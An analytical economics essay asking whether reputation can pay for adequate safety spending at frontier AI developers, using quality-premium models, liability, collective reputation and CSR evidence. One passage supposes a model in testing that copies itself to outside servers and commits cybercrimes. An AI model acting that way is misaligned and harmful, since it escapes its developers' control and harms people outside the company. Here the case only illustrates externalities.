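# Can market reputation alone pay for adequate safety work at AI developers?

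## What safety work costs and who might pay for it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies also do *safety work*, meaning research, testing, monitoring, security and delay intended to reduce harm from an AI system. Safety work costs money, but developers can't bill customers for the accidents it prevents, so they have to fund it from elsewhere in the business.

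One proposed source of funding is the developer's reputation. Proponents argue that customers, investors and engineers prefer a company they believe to be careful, and that this preference brings in enough to cover the cost of being careful. Anthropic had a similar aim, which its chief executive described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as showing that a developer can "build carefully and succeed commercially" (Amodei, 2026). Critics answer that speed is far more profitable than care. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports their case alongside a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over the next five years, a sum on which developers must earn a profit.

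The dispute is old, but the cost of safety work has risen. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that developers must also slow the rate at which their models improve. A slowdown costs a company much more than a testing team. If reputation can cover even that cost, governments have little to add, but if it covers only part, it matters a great deal which part.

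### Four costs

The most visible cost is paying researchers to study why a model misbehaves, testers to try to make it misbehave, and engineers to guard it against theft. The next is computing power, because every safety test and every round of safety training runs on expensive chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing and talent, and found that such costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

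The cost of delay is harder to estimate because it appears in no budget. A developer that holds a model back for two more months of testing, or never releases it, loses whatever it would have earned by being early. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, wrote that an early company can gain customers who find it inconvenient to switch later, and first access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They also noted that a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find this advantage is often larger. The cost of delay therefore depends on how much being first is worth in AI, which they did not claim to know.

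The last cost is lost business. A developer can decline to build a product or serve a customer, or it can sell a weaker product than it could, such as self-driving cars with a speed limit (an example from Askell and colleagues). In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful use" under a contract worth $200 million. Anthropic refused to allow autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a profile of the company on a personal website. More than the contract was at stake, because officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law that governments normally keep for national emergencies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gave no total.

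Some of this spending also improves the product, which gives developers a reason to fund it even without a gain in reputation. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers devised it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful. Safety spending on staff and computing often has both benefits. Delaying a release sometimes does too, when the developer uses the extra weeks to fix faults that customers would have met. Withholding a model or turning away a buyer does not improve any product the developer sells.

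Even within research, some safety topics have more commercial use than others. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways of using human feedback, one was about "model organisms of misalignment" (small deliberate demonstrations of deception or similar behavior on which researchers can test remedies), and none were about the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Delaney and colleagues then asked whether reputation, regulation or usefulness gave companies a reason to work on each topic. They found three topics with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: model organisms, risks from interacting AI systems, and "safety by design", which attempts to build systems that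 can be proven safe. The count is now more than two years old, and it measures publications, not spending.

### How developers earn and raise money

Frontier developers mostly sell access to their models. Consumers pay a monthly subscription, while businesses often pay by the token, a short piece of text, and build the models into their own products. Most of a developer's expense is computing power, which it has to commit to years before it knows what the resulting models will earn, so it needs investors as well as customers. Google DeepMind can draw on its parent company. Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still holds $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, but it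 has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Those commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast. A developer in this position can afford a large safety team, but it would have trouble meeting its commitments if customers found a rival's model clearly better for a long time.

The money also passes through several firms, which affects who has a reason to pay for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run its model as a customer-service chatbot. When the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a cancellation, the traveler blames the agency. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency may then add its own safety training before the agencies compete for travelers.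 An agency's cost per sale is *c* = *a* + *b*/*n*ᵝ, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the size of the extra cost from accidents, *n* is the amount of safety training data and *β* is how readily the model learns from it. Each additional unit of data reduces accidents by less than the one before.

In this model, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit, because each hopes to win business from the others. The developer may spend less than that level, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain that a safer AI model brings to every agency. Tsoy finds a similar result when the developer itself is liable for accidents. The analysis is theoretical and uses no market data. It covers everyday errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and explicitly excludes catastrophes.

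### Some terms

*Reputation* is the extra future income a firm earns because others expect it to keep its promises. A bank pays for reputation when it pays more for one model than for an equally capable rival because it trusts the developer to keep the bank's records private. Reputation depends on the trust of *trading partners*, meaning anyone who deals with the firm and can withdraw, such as a customer, investor, supplier or employee. A safety researcher who can leave for a competitor is a trading partner, and sometimes a more important one than a customer.

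A *third party* is someone who is harmed by a firm's product but neither buys from the firm nor invests in it. For example, a stranger might use an image model to turn someone's photograph into a fake nude. An *externality* is a cost that falls on third parties and so does not appear in the firm's accounts. If a criminal uses a model to write code that shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital pays for the damage, and the developer still keeps the criminal's subscription fee.

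A *credence quality* is one that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. A company can find out within weeks whether a model writes good software, but it cannot learn from a year of trouble-free use whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. Much of what safety work provides is a credence quality. Economists have worked out that buyers' trust can sustain other kinds of quality roughly when the price leaves the seller enough profit that cheating is not worth the loss of future sales.

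*Adequate safety investment* means spending on safety until another dollar would prevent no more than a dollar of expected harm, including harm to third parties. Suppose another $10 million of testing would prevent $40 million of expected harm, but the developer would bear only $6 million of that harm, through lost customers and more expensive capital. Adequate safety investment includes this testing, but a developer that counts only its own losses will skip it.

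### Markets, liability and regulation

According to Askell and colleagues, incentives to make products safe usually come from market forces, from liability law, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, and from regulation by governments or the industry itself. Market forces can be enough on their own, but only under demanding conditions. The company and its buyers must both know how safe the product is, although buyers can learn this either before they buy or from watching what goes wrong afterwards. Buyers must also care enough to pay less for a dangerous product or stop buying it.

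Askell and colleagues doubted that AI meets these conditions. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network any more than an airline passenger can inspect the flight software, and waiting to see which systems fail is a poor way to learn about irreversible failures. The developers themselves may not know how dangerous a system is, and an overconfident company spends too little on safety without any bad intent. Some harms are also externalities, which fall on people other than the buyer. When a court buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, a biased prediction hurts the defendant, not the court. If AI advances in sudden leaps, a company might also gain a huge lead before the market can react to its conduct.

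Competition can also weaken safety work. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that cuts its testing improves its expected position at its rivals' expense, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. In this *race to the bottom*, all of them can end up in about the same positions as before, with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet do not race to the bottom on safety. They argue that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised minimum safety standards in older industries. That seems right, though it leaves open how much the market contributed.

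They wrote three years before ChatGPT, and they were analyzing pessimistic cases, not making a forecast. They also doubted that liability and regulation would work smoothly, since a company can't pay more in damages than it owns and regulators may understand the technology too poorly to write good rules.

### The main positions

Anthropic calls its view the *race to the top*. Amodei describes this as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread them. It does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. The best-described mechanism is hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says customers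 and the media "sometimes" have the same effect. Anthropic makes a stronger claim about demand in its statement of values, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, which calls building trustworthy and secure systems a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees".

Amodei's argument for a race to the top is about influencing rivals as much as earning income, and a company might influence its rivals without covering its costs. The evidence for the argument is mostly Amodei's own experience. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that pressure from regulators could also explain why competing developers wrote similar safety frameworks. *Don't rely on a race to the top* also questions how quickly rivals follow, since Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic's. Amodei doesn't present the race to the top as sufficient either. The same essay calls commercial pressure towards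 the bottom "very real" and proposes legislation.

Some investors argue instead that safety is a business in its own right. Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* explains the reasoning behind the Safe AI Fund, which backs start-ups that sell protective tools and services, including defenses against cyberattacks and insurance standards for AI agents. Ralston's precedents are cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry, and air travel, which billions of people use without worry because it became safe. If the fund is right, other companies will pay for many safeguards, but a frontier developer may still earn nothing by delaying its own model. Ralston concedes that profit alone is unlikely to resolve the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned systems, and that these require public investment and international cooperation.

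Aviation also supports the opposite argument. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of early airlines with thin margins, which sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares low. Competing firms tend to underspend on safety where fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little and users attract more users. The market for general-purpose AI has all three features. The report acknowledges that reputational damage might create stronger incentives than short-term competition suggests, and notes the lack of direct studies of safety spending in AI.

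In the 2026 edition, under the heading "market failures", Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on whether these measures work in the long run. They make no policy recommendations.

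Others see no reason to treat AI developers differently from any other company with investors to satisfy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls an unregulated race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and notes that the company now calling for restraint is in the lead. An anonymous participant in a survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), attributed the incentive to "privatized profits but socialized harms". Developers can take too little care even without bad motives, since a start-up that misses its growth targets can lose its backers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this fear for survival, on top of the race itself, pushes care over rare catastrophes further below the efficient level. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reported that in February 2026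 even Anthropic softened the central commitment of its safety framework, arguing that one company's pledge would not survive among rivals without such limits.

Askell and colleagues also reasoned as if developers cared only about profit. They meant this as a worst case and did not believe it, because companies consist of people, many of whom care what their products do. They also worried that the assumption could be self-fulfilling, since a company treated as a pure profit-seeker for long enough may become one.

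## How a good name can pay for quality, and when it cannot

A company that cares only about profit may still keep its promises if breaking them would lose it enough future business. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how much future business has to be at stake. Their reasoning also shows which kinds of safety work a developer's reputation can pay for.

### The price of a kept promise

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market where nobody can sue over a broken promise, managers place no value on honesty, and buyers cannot judge a product's quality until they have used it. Buyers do know which firm made the product, and a cheated buyer tells every other buyer at once, at no cost. From then on, nobody believes that firm's claims of high quality.

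Even under these very favorable conditions, reputation fails when competition drives the price down to cost. Suppose a good product costs $100 to make, including a normal return for investors, and a poor one that looks the same costs $90. At a price of $100, an honest firm makes no extra profit in any year, so it loses nothing if its customers leave. It can gain $10 a unit by selling them the poor product before they find out, so every firm cheats. Buyers who foresee this won't pay more than $90, so nobody makes the good product, even though many buyers would have paid $100 for it.

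A price above cost solves the problem because it gives the firm a profit to lose. Klein and Leffler compared this *quality premium* to "protection money" that buyers pay for honest treatment. Shapiro calculated the size of the premium for a firm that sells one unit per period. The calculation appears in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the working paper behind *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983).

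Let c_H be the cost of a good unit, c_L the cost of a poor one, *r* the interest rate per period and *d* the chance per period that buyers discover any cheating. A firm that skimps for one period saves c_H − c_L. With probability *d* buyers find out, and the firm loses its premium (the price minus c_H) in every later period. An endless stream of equal payments is worth one payment divided by the interest rate, so the expected loss is *d* × (price − c_H)/*r*. Honesty pays when this loss is at least as large as the saving, which means that

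price ≥ c_H + (r/d)(c_H − c_L)

A firm that plans to keep cheating until buyers notice faces the same condition. In Shapiro's basic case, buyers always notice after one period, so *d* is 1. Shapiro also showed that a chance of escaping notice has the same effect as a higher interest rate.

Suppose interest is 10% a year and the good product costs $10 more to make than the poor one. If poor quality is certain to be discovered within the year, the required premium is only $1, and the good product sells for $101. If the chance of discovery is 2% a year, the premium is $50 and the price is $150. Buyers would then pay $60 more than for an openly poor product, for an improvement that costs $10. Klein and Leffler pointed out that the premium can exceed what the better quality is worth to buyers, in which case nobody supplies the better product.

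Shapiro gives a product's safety features as an example of a quality that buyers struggle to detect even after purchase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some harms as diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and these have the same effect as a low *d*. A developer could skip testing whether its models help with biological weapons, and customers might not notice for decades.

In a competitive market, a firm that earns a premium has no spare money for more safety work. In Shapiro's model, new firms have no reputation, so they must first sell a good product at the price of a poor one, losing $10 on the first unit. A premium of $1 a year is a 10% return on that $10. In Klein and Leffler's version, firms compete the profit away by spending on advertising, signs and other assets that are worthless without the firm's good name. The price covers the cost of the promised quality, so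 reputation can pay for that quality, but the premium on top is a return on the cost of becoming trusted.

### What makes the premium larger or smaller

Frequent purchases help because a cheated customer can leave sooner. A chatbot subscriber typically pays every month, and interest of 10% a year is about 0.8% a month. If customers notice a fault within the month, the premium only has to be 0.8% of the monthly cost gap. But monthly billing helps very little with hidden faults. If a fault has a 2% chance of being discovered each year, or about 0.17% each month, the premium still has to be almost five times the cost gap.

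Growth also lowers the premium because, as Klein and Leffler noted, a firm expecting higher sales has more to lose. In the formula above, sales growth of 5% a year would cut the premium roughly in half. This helps frontier developers, whose revenue has grown much faster than that. Selling several products helps too, if customers who catch the firm cheating on one buy less of all the others. To the extent that its users react that way, a company like Google would lose search and email business if it were caught cheating on its AI models.

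A firm can reassure buyers with assets as well as with a price premium. Klein and Leffler counted anything that loses its value when customers leave, including machines that are hard to resell and long contracts with suppliers. By this reasoning, Anthropic's commitment to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power gives it a reason to behave well, but only to the extent that it could not pass the capacity on to another company. It probably could do so while chips are in demand.

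Sometimes no premium is high enough to prevent cheating. If everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale, the firm will cheat on that sale because it has no later business to lose. Buyers foresee this and pay only for poor quality in the last period. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. Klein and Leffler showed that reputation can still work if the date is uncertain, so an ordinary risk of bankruptcy does not stop it from working. Reputation would restrain a developer less if the developer expected its next model to decide the competition, since it would give little weight to later sales.

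The premium also fails to deter cheating if a dishonest firm can expand hugely before buyers react. At an interest rate of 5%, Klein and Leffler's condition holds as long as cheating does not raise output more than 20-fold. They give money, which costs almost nothing to print, as an example of a product unsuited to the mechanism. Copying an AI model is also nearly free, but answering customers' questions takes computing power, which limits how fast a dishonest developer could grow.

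Competition is a more practical worry. In Klein and Leffler's market, rivals cannot undercut the honest price, because buyers know what good quality costs and treat anything cheaper as a sign of cheating. Buyers of AI don't know what good quality costs, so they can't tell whether a model at half the price of another comes from a developer that skimps on testing or from one with better engineers. Klein and Leffler recognized that buyers are usually uncertain about costs, and suggested that conspicuous spending on advertising could reassure them that a premium exists. But according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, economists have since found, in theoretical work, that reputation does less for product safety as the number of firms rises or their products become more alike.

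Even without these difficulties, reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a lag, as Shapiro (1982) argued in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*. When sellers choose their quality once and for all, buyers correctly come to expect lower quality than sellers would provide if buyers could see it from the start.

### Promising enough

A developer could keep every promise it made and still do too little safety work, because the condition for honesty does not determine how much it promises. Customers pay for the quality they want for themselves. A bank will pay a developer to protect its records, and the developer may do so perfectly, while neither spends anything to prevent a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital.

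A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that spending *s* on safety reduces the chance of a disaster from p₀ to p₀·e^(−ks), so that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. The constant *k* measures how well the money works. The disaster would do harm *L*, of which the developer bears a share *h*, for example through lost customers. The developer wants to minimize its spending plus its own expected loss:

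s + h·L·p₀·e^(−ks)

It stops when one more dollar saves it exactly one dollar, which happens at s = (1/k)·ln(k·h·p₀·L). Adequate safety investment counts the whole harm, so *h* becomes 1. Subtracting one amount from the other leaves a shortfall of

(1/k)·ln(1/h)

As long as the developer spends anything, the result depends only on the developer's share of the harm and how effective the spending is, not on the size of the disaster or its initial probability.

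If each $1 billion spent on safety halves the risk and the developer bears one thousandth of the harm, the developer will spend about $10 billion too little, because ten halvings reduce a risk about a thousandfold. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of the world's output. Adequate investment would be $12.8 billion, which would leave a risk of about 1 in 69,000. The developer would spend $2.8 billion, which would leave a risk of about 1 in 69. If the initial chance were 1%, the developer would spend nothing.

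These results depend on how risk changes with spending, which nobody knows for AI disasters. If risk instead fell in inverse proportion to spending, the same developer would spend about 3% of the adequate amount. Under either assumption, the remaining risk is far higher than it should be, and perfect honesty would not reduce it. A higher *d* makes the developer's promises more credible, and a higher *h* makes the developer want to promise more.

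The developer's share of the loss depends heavily on who gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes accidents that harm a firm's customers from those that harm outsiders, and gives a large AI example of each. In the first, a company uses another firm's coding agent, which introduces a bug that shuts down a major technology platform. Customers of the coding agent would notice, and many would leave. In the second, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The victims aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Existing customers might leave in disgust or out of fear for themselves, but nothing ensures that the lost business is proportional to the harm.

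### Disasters that cost more than the company is worth

A company's reputation is part of its value, so it cannot lose more from a damaged reputation than it is worth, even if every customer, investor and employee reacts as strongly as possible. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $100 trillion of harm therefore bears at most one thousandth of that harm, the same share as in the example above.

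Under this cap, the developer's share of the harm, *h*, shrinks as the disaster grows. A developer worth *V* bears only V/L of a harm *L* larger than *V*, so it spends (1/k)·ln(k·p₀·V), which does not depend on *L*. If each $1 billion halves the risk, making such a disaster ten times as costly raises adequate investment by $3.3 billion but leaves the developer's own spending unchanged.

Legal scholars call the same problem *judgment-proofness*, meaning that a defendant that cannot pay full damages takes too little care to avoid them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports strong evidence of it from studies of environmental damage, but concludes that it is not the main distortion among frontier developers. Its test was whether each company could survive an unexpected bill of about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but in 2025 many start-ups, including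 Anthropic, plausibly could not. Anthropic now has $131 billion in cash, enough to cover the bill several times over.

That conclusion seems right for a $20 billion accident. But the article uses this figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and the worst disasters people fear from AI would cost far more. Even the largest technology companies would bear only part of a loss of several trillion dollars. The article also objects that the usual argument ignores a firm's future profits and everything its managers value besides money. Counting future profits in *V* answers the first objection. The second is fair, since managers who would themselves suffer in a global disaster have a reason to prevent it, but that reason does not depend on reputation.

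### When the whole industry shares a reputation

A developer's conduct can also damage its competitors. Klein and Leffler noted that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, a firm that cuts quality drives customers away from the whole industry and bears only part of the loss. AI developers have separate brands, but a frightening enough accident might make the public distrust all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, and treats it as a collective action problem, because every developer would benefit from preventing such an accident but would rather the others paid.

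Suppose an accident at any of eight similar developers would hurt all eight equally. Each developer counts only an eighth of the industry's loss when it decides how much to spend on safety. By the earlier formula, if each $1 billion halves the risk of an accident at one developer, each will spend $3 billion less than would be best for the industry as a whole. This is on top of any shortfall from harm to people outside the industry.

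*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a group's reputation as the combined reputations of its members. Outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they also judge the member by the group's past behavior. Past misconduct can therefore weaken the incentive to behave well even for members who had no part in it, because good behavior earns them less trust than it should. A careful developer that enters the market after a scandal might have this problem.

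Sharing a name can sometimes improve quality. *The benefit of collective reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2019) compares two firms that sell under one brand with two that sell under their own. In the long run, the shared brand tempts each firm to rely on the other's investment, but in the short run it makes each less tempted to exploit a good reputation by letting quality slip. *Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2015) identifies another advantage for small producers, such as those that share a regional name. Buyers see more of the group's past quality than they would of any one firm's, which can make investment worthwhile for firms too small to build a reputation alone. Frontier developers are large and already well known, so this second advantage probably does little for them.

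*Collective Brand Reputation*, by Nocke and Strausz, studies a case closer to AI, in which a global firm and many local firms both affect the quality customers get, as in a franchise. Pooling evidence from every market reveals more about the global firm but makes poor work by any one local firm harder to detect. An AI developer resembles the global firm because thousands of products use the same model. If a fault appears in many of them, the model is a more likely cause than any one company's use of it.

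### Selling through other companies

The developer in Tsoy's model chooses its safety training before it bargains over fees, and the travel agencies add their own afterwards. An agency's cost per sale is *c* = *a* + *b*/*n*ᵝ, where *n* is the agency's own safety data plus the developer's, which counts for less because it is less relevant to selling holidays. The term *b* represents accident costs from a damaged reputation or a regulator's fines.

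Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole, because the industry gains nothing when a customer moves from one agency to another. With five agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and a *β* of 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that agencies aim for about 1.5 times the safety data that would maximize the industry's profit. This is still slightly less than the amount that would be best if travelers' benefits from cheaper trips were also counted. Tsoy finds that agencies exceed that higher standard too when competition is strong enough.

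The developer's underinvestment can be much larger. Suppose a developer charges by subscription, gets half of the gain from each deal and has data that transfers moderately well to the agencies' work. If the agencies also train the model themselves, the developer will collect about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more data, but each negotiates alone.

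This underinvestment does not make the final product less safe as long as the agencies do some training of their own, because they make up exactly for whatever the developer leaves out. The work does cost more, because each agency repeats what the developer could have done once. If the agencies leave all the training to the developer, final safety depends on the developer. It may then invest less or more than is best for the industry, because rivalry among the agencies also raises what each will pay for a safer model. Competition from other developers and from models that anyone can download and run mainly reduces the fees a developer can charge. But an agency that switched to a downloadable model would usually end up with less safety training in total, because nobody would be adding the developer's share.

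Tsoy's results are encouraging about the everyday errors that embarrass a company in front of its customers. They do not extend to catastrophes, even with a very large *b*, because the solution assumes that accident costs are small compared with the market. *b* also includes only costs that the agency itself bears. If its chatbot helped a swindler rob strangers, and no customer or regulator ever traced the theft to the chatbot, the agency would have no reason to train against such misuse.

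### What small failures can tell buyers

Disasters are rare, but defenders of reputation have a good argument that customers need not wait for one to learn that a developer is careless. Careless companies also have small accidents, and these happen often. A customer who sees a model leak private messages or ignore plain instructions may reasonably doubt the developer's precautions against worse failures. Customers also don't need to judge each incident perfectly. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) studied markets where buyers can judge quality only imperfectly, even after using the product. It found that better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

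If the reply is right, the relevant *d* is the chance that customers notice carelessness of any kind. Raising it from 2% to 50% a year would cut the premium in the earlier example from $50 to $2, which many customers would pay.

That works if the same effort prevents both small and large failures. Security is a promising case because the controls that keep intruders away from customers' records also help protect the model from theft, so customers can learn something about both from a leak of records. A developer's general habits, such as whether managers listen to engineers who report faults, may also affect both kinds of failure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that work to prevent catastrophes should also reduce the risk of human extinction, to the extent that the two risks are related.

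It works much less well if a developer can prevent the small failures separately. Suppose half of the $10 cost gap pays for work that prevents visible errors, which customers would have a 50% chance of noticing each year. The other half prevents only rare disasters, with a 2% chance of discovery. Stopping a developer from doing the first half properly and skipping the second takes a premium of $25, which is less than $50 but far more than $2. The more closely customers watch for small failures, the more reason a developer has to move money towards preventing them specifically. For example, more safety data might stop a chatbot from giving bad legal advice but leave it just as likely to help someone design a pathogen.

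Small failures also have to be visible and traceable to the right company. When a travel agency's chatbot makes a mistake, the traveler may not know which developer's model it runs on, but the agency does and can complain or switch developers. Business customers may therefore be better judges than the public.

At best, customers can learn from small failures how careful a developer is. This doesn't make them want more care than they need to protect their own interests. They would want more only if they objected to harm to strangers and were willing to pay more, or accept a less capable model, to avoid it.

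## Whether ethical firms are more profitable

In theory, reputation can pay for only some kinds of careful conduct. Since the 1970s, business researchers have studied how much it pays in practice in many industries. They usually call the conduct *corporate social responsibility*, or CSR, which covers anything a company does that appears to benefit society, such as giving to charity, treating staff well or polluting less. Investors use a similar term, ESG, for a company's environmental, social and governance record. Most studies compare a company's score for such conduct with its profits or share price.

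Responsible companies are slightly more profitable on average, but it is much less clear that their responsibility causes the higher profits. Very little of the evidence concerns conduct as expensive as delaying a major product.

### How to read a correlation

A correlation measures how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means a company's responsibility score doesn't help predict its profits, and 1 means it predicts them exactly. In a *meta-analysis*, researchers collect every study they can find, convert each finding into a correlation and average the results, usually giving more weight to studies with more observations. Many then adjust the average upwards, because crude measures of responsibility or profit make a real link look weaker than it is.

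Squaring the correlation between responsibility and profits gives the share of the variation in profits that is associated with responsibility. For a correlation of 0.10, that share is 1%.

Even so, a small correlation can matter to a business. *Evidence on Social and Financial Performance* (Berchicci and King, 2020) examined about 2,000 American companies. Their annual return on assets (profit as a percentage of everything the company owns) averaged 4.2%, with a standard deviation of 12.1 percentage points. The correlation between return and responsibility was 0.07 to 0.08, depending on the scoring method. At 0.07, the expected return for a company that scores better than about five in six others is 5.1% instead of 4.2%, or a fifth more profit. The gain for a typical company is probably smaller, because a few companies with enormous losses inflate the standard deviation. Responsibility may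 also not be the cause of the higher return.

### What the reviews found

The best-known early meta-analysis, *Corporate social and financial performance* (Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, 2003), pooled 52 studies with 33,878 observations and found an average correlation of 0.18, or about 0.36 after correcting for measurement error. It concluded that corporate virtue "is likely to pay off". Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh (2009) pooled 214 studies and found a weaker correlation of 0.13.

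In *ESG and financial performance*, Friede, Busch and Bassen (2015) examined 60 reviews covering about 2,200 separate studies and reported that roughly 90% of studies found a "nonnegative" link. This figure, which investors often quote, means little because it includes studies that found no clear link. It comes largely from *vote counting*, which sorts studies by whether they found a statistically significant positive link, a significant negative link or neither. In the 35 reviews that used this method, 48% of results were positive, 11% were negative and 41% were neutral or mixed. Even if responsibility had no effect on profits, about 97% of studies would count as "nonnegative" under the usual statistical test. It is more useful to know that positive results outnumbered negative ones by more than four to one. Vote counting also ignores the size of each effect, so Friede and colleagues separately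 combined 25 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.11, or 0.15 after correction.

*Strategic CSR* (Vishwanathan, van Oosterhout and colleagues, 2019), the largest recent meta-analysis to work from the original studies, found an average of only 0.07 over 344 studies. The table gives each review's average before any correction for measurement error.

| Review | Studies pooled | Average correlation | Variation in financial results it accounts for |
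|---|---|---|---|
| Orlitzky and colleagues | 52 | 0.18 | 3.4% |
| Margolis and colleagues | 214 | 0.13 | 1.8% |
| Friede and colleagues | about 1,900, with some overlap | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Vishwanathan and colleagues | 344 | 0.07 | 0.5% |

The averages fell partly because later reviews relied less on companies' descriptions of themselves. Vishwanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 when a survey measured responsibility, but 0.05 when an outside party rated it. Studies published before 1998 also averaged a higher correlation than later ones, 0.14 compared with 0.03, perhaps because responsible practices had become too common to set a company apart. However, Friede and colleagues found no decline over time in 551 studies.

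*Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance?* (Atz, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a review from New York University's Stern business school, classified 238 papers from 2015 to 2020 and separated two questions that earlier reviews had often mixed. Of the papers on company performance, 60% found that responsible companies do better. Of the papers on investor returns, 38% found that investors earn more by buying such companies, and on average the returns were no different from those on ordinary investments. Rockefeller Asset Management, an investment manager, paid for the data collection, which makes the unflattering result for investors more believable.

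*Meta-analyses on Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR)* (Velte, 2021) surveyed 54 meta-analyses and also concluded that responsibility raises financial performance, though it noted that the measures differ widely. The more recent *Exploring the Nexus Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Financial Performance* (El Maaroufi and Bouaziz, 2025) adds little. It is presented as a meta-analysis, but it tallied the conclusions of 29 open-access review articles without averaging any effects. It counted 65% as positive, 20% as finding no link and 15% as negative.

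### Whether responsibility is the cause

Responsible companies could be more profitable simply because profitable companies can afford good works. Vishwanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between a company's past financial performance and its later responsibility, nearly as large as the 0.07 correlation they were trying to explain. Company size also correlates with responsibility, at 0.16. Orlitzky and colleagues thought that causation ran both ways, with responsibility and profit reinforcing each other, according to *Corporate social and financial performance*, a summary of their paper by the business school TIAS.

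Researchers can try to remove such influences statistically. When Vishwanathan and colleagues pooled results that held other company traits constant, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.03. The average was 0.02 among those results that also came from methods designed to deal with reverse causation, such as finding an outside event that changes a company's responsibility but affects its profits in no other way. On the American figures above, 0.02 corresponds to about a quarter of a percentage point of return on assets.

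A company that is well run, or in a comfortable industry, may be both responsible and profitable for decades without either causing the other. To account for this, Berchicci and King gave each company its own baseline, so that only year-to-year changes counted. They ran 1,024 versions of this comparison, with different measures and controls. Only eight gave a positive estimate, none of them statistically significant, while 60 gave a significantly negative one. In the version that best fitted the data on return on assets, a rise of one standard deviation in responsibility was followed by a return about 0.27 points lower the next year.

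Berchicci and King did not claim to have measured cause. They suggested that the costs of responsibility may come immediately and the benefits more than a year later, too late for their method to detect. Year-to-year changes in a rating are also noisy, which pushes estimates towards zero. But almost none of the 1,024 versions showed responsibility raising profits, which would be hard to explain if the effect were strong and quick.

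The best evidence that acting responsibly can increase profits comes from close shareholder votes. In *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, Flammer (2015) compared companies where shareholder proposals, such as adopting an environmental policy, barely passed with companies where they barely failed. The two groups should be similar, since chance more or less decides which companies adopt the policy. Flammer found that narrow passage raised the share price and that profits, sales growth and labor productivity later improved.

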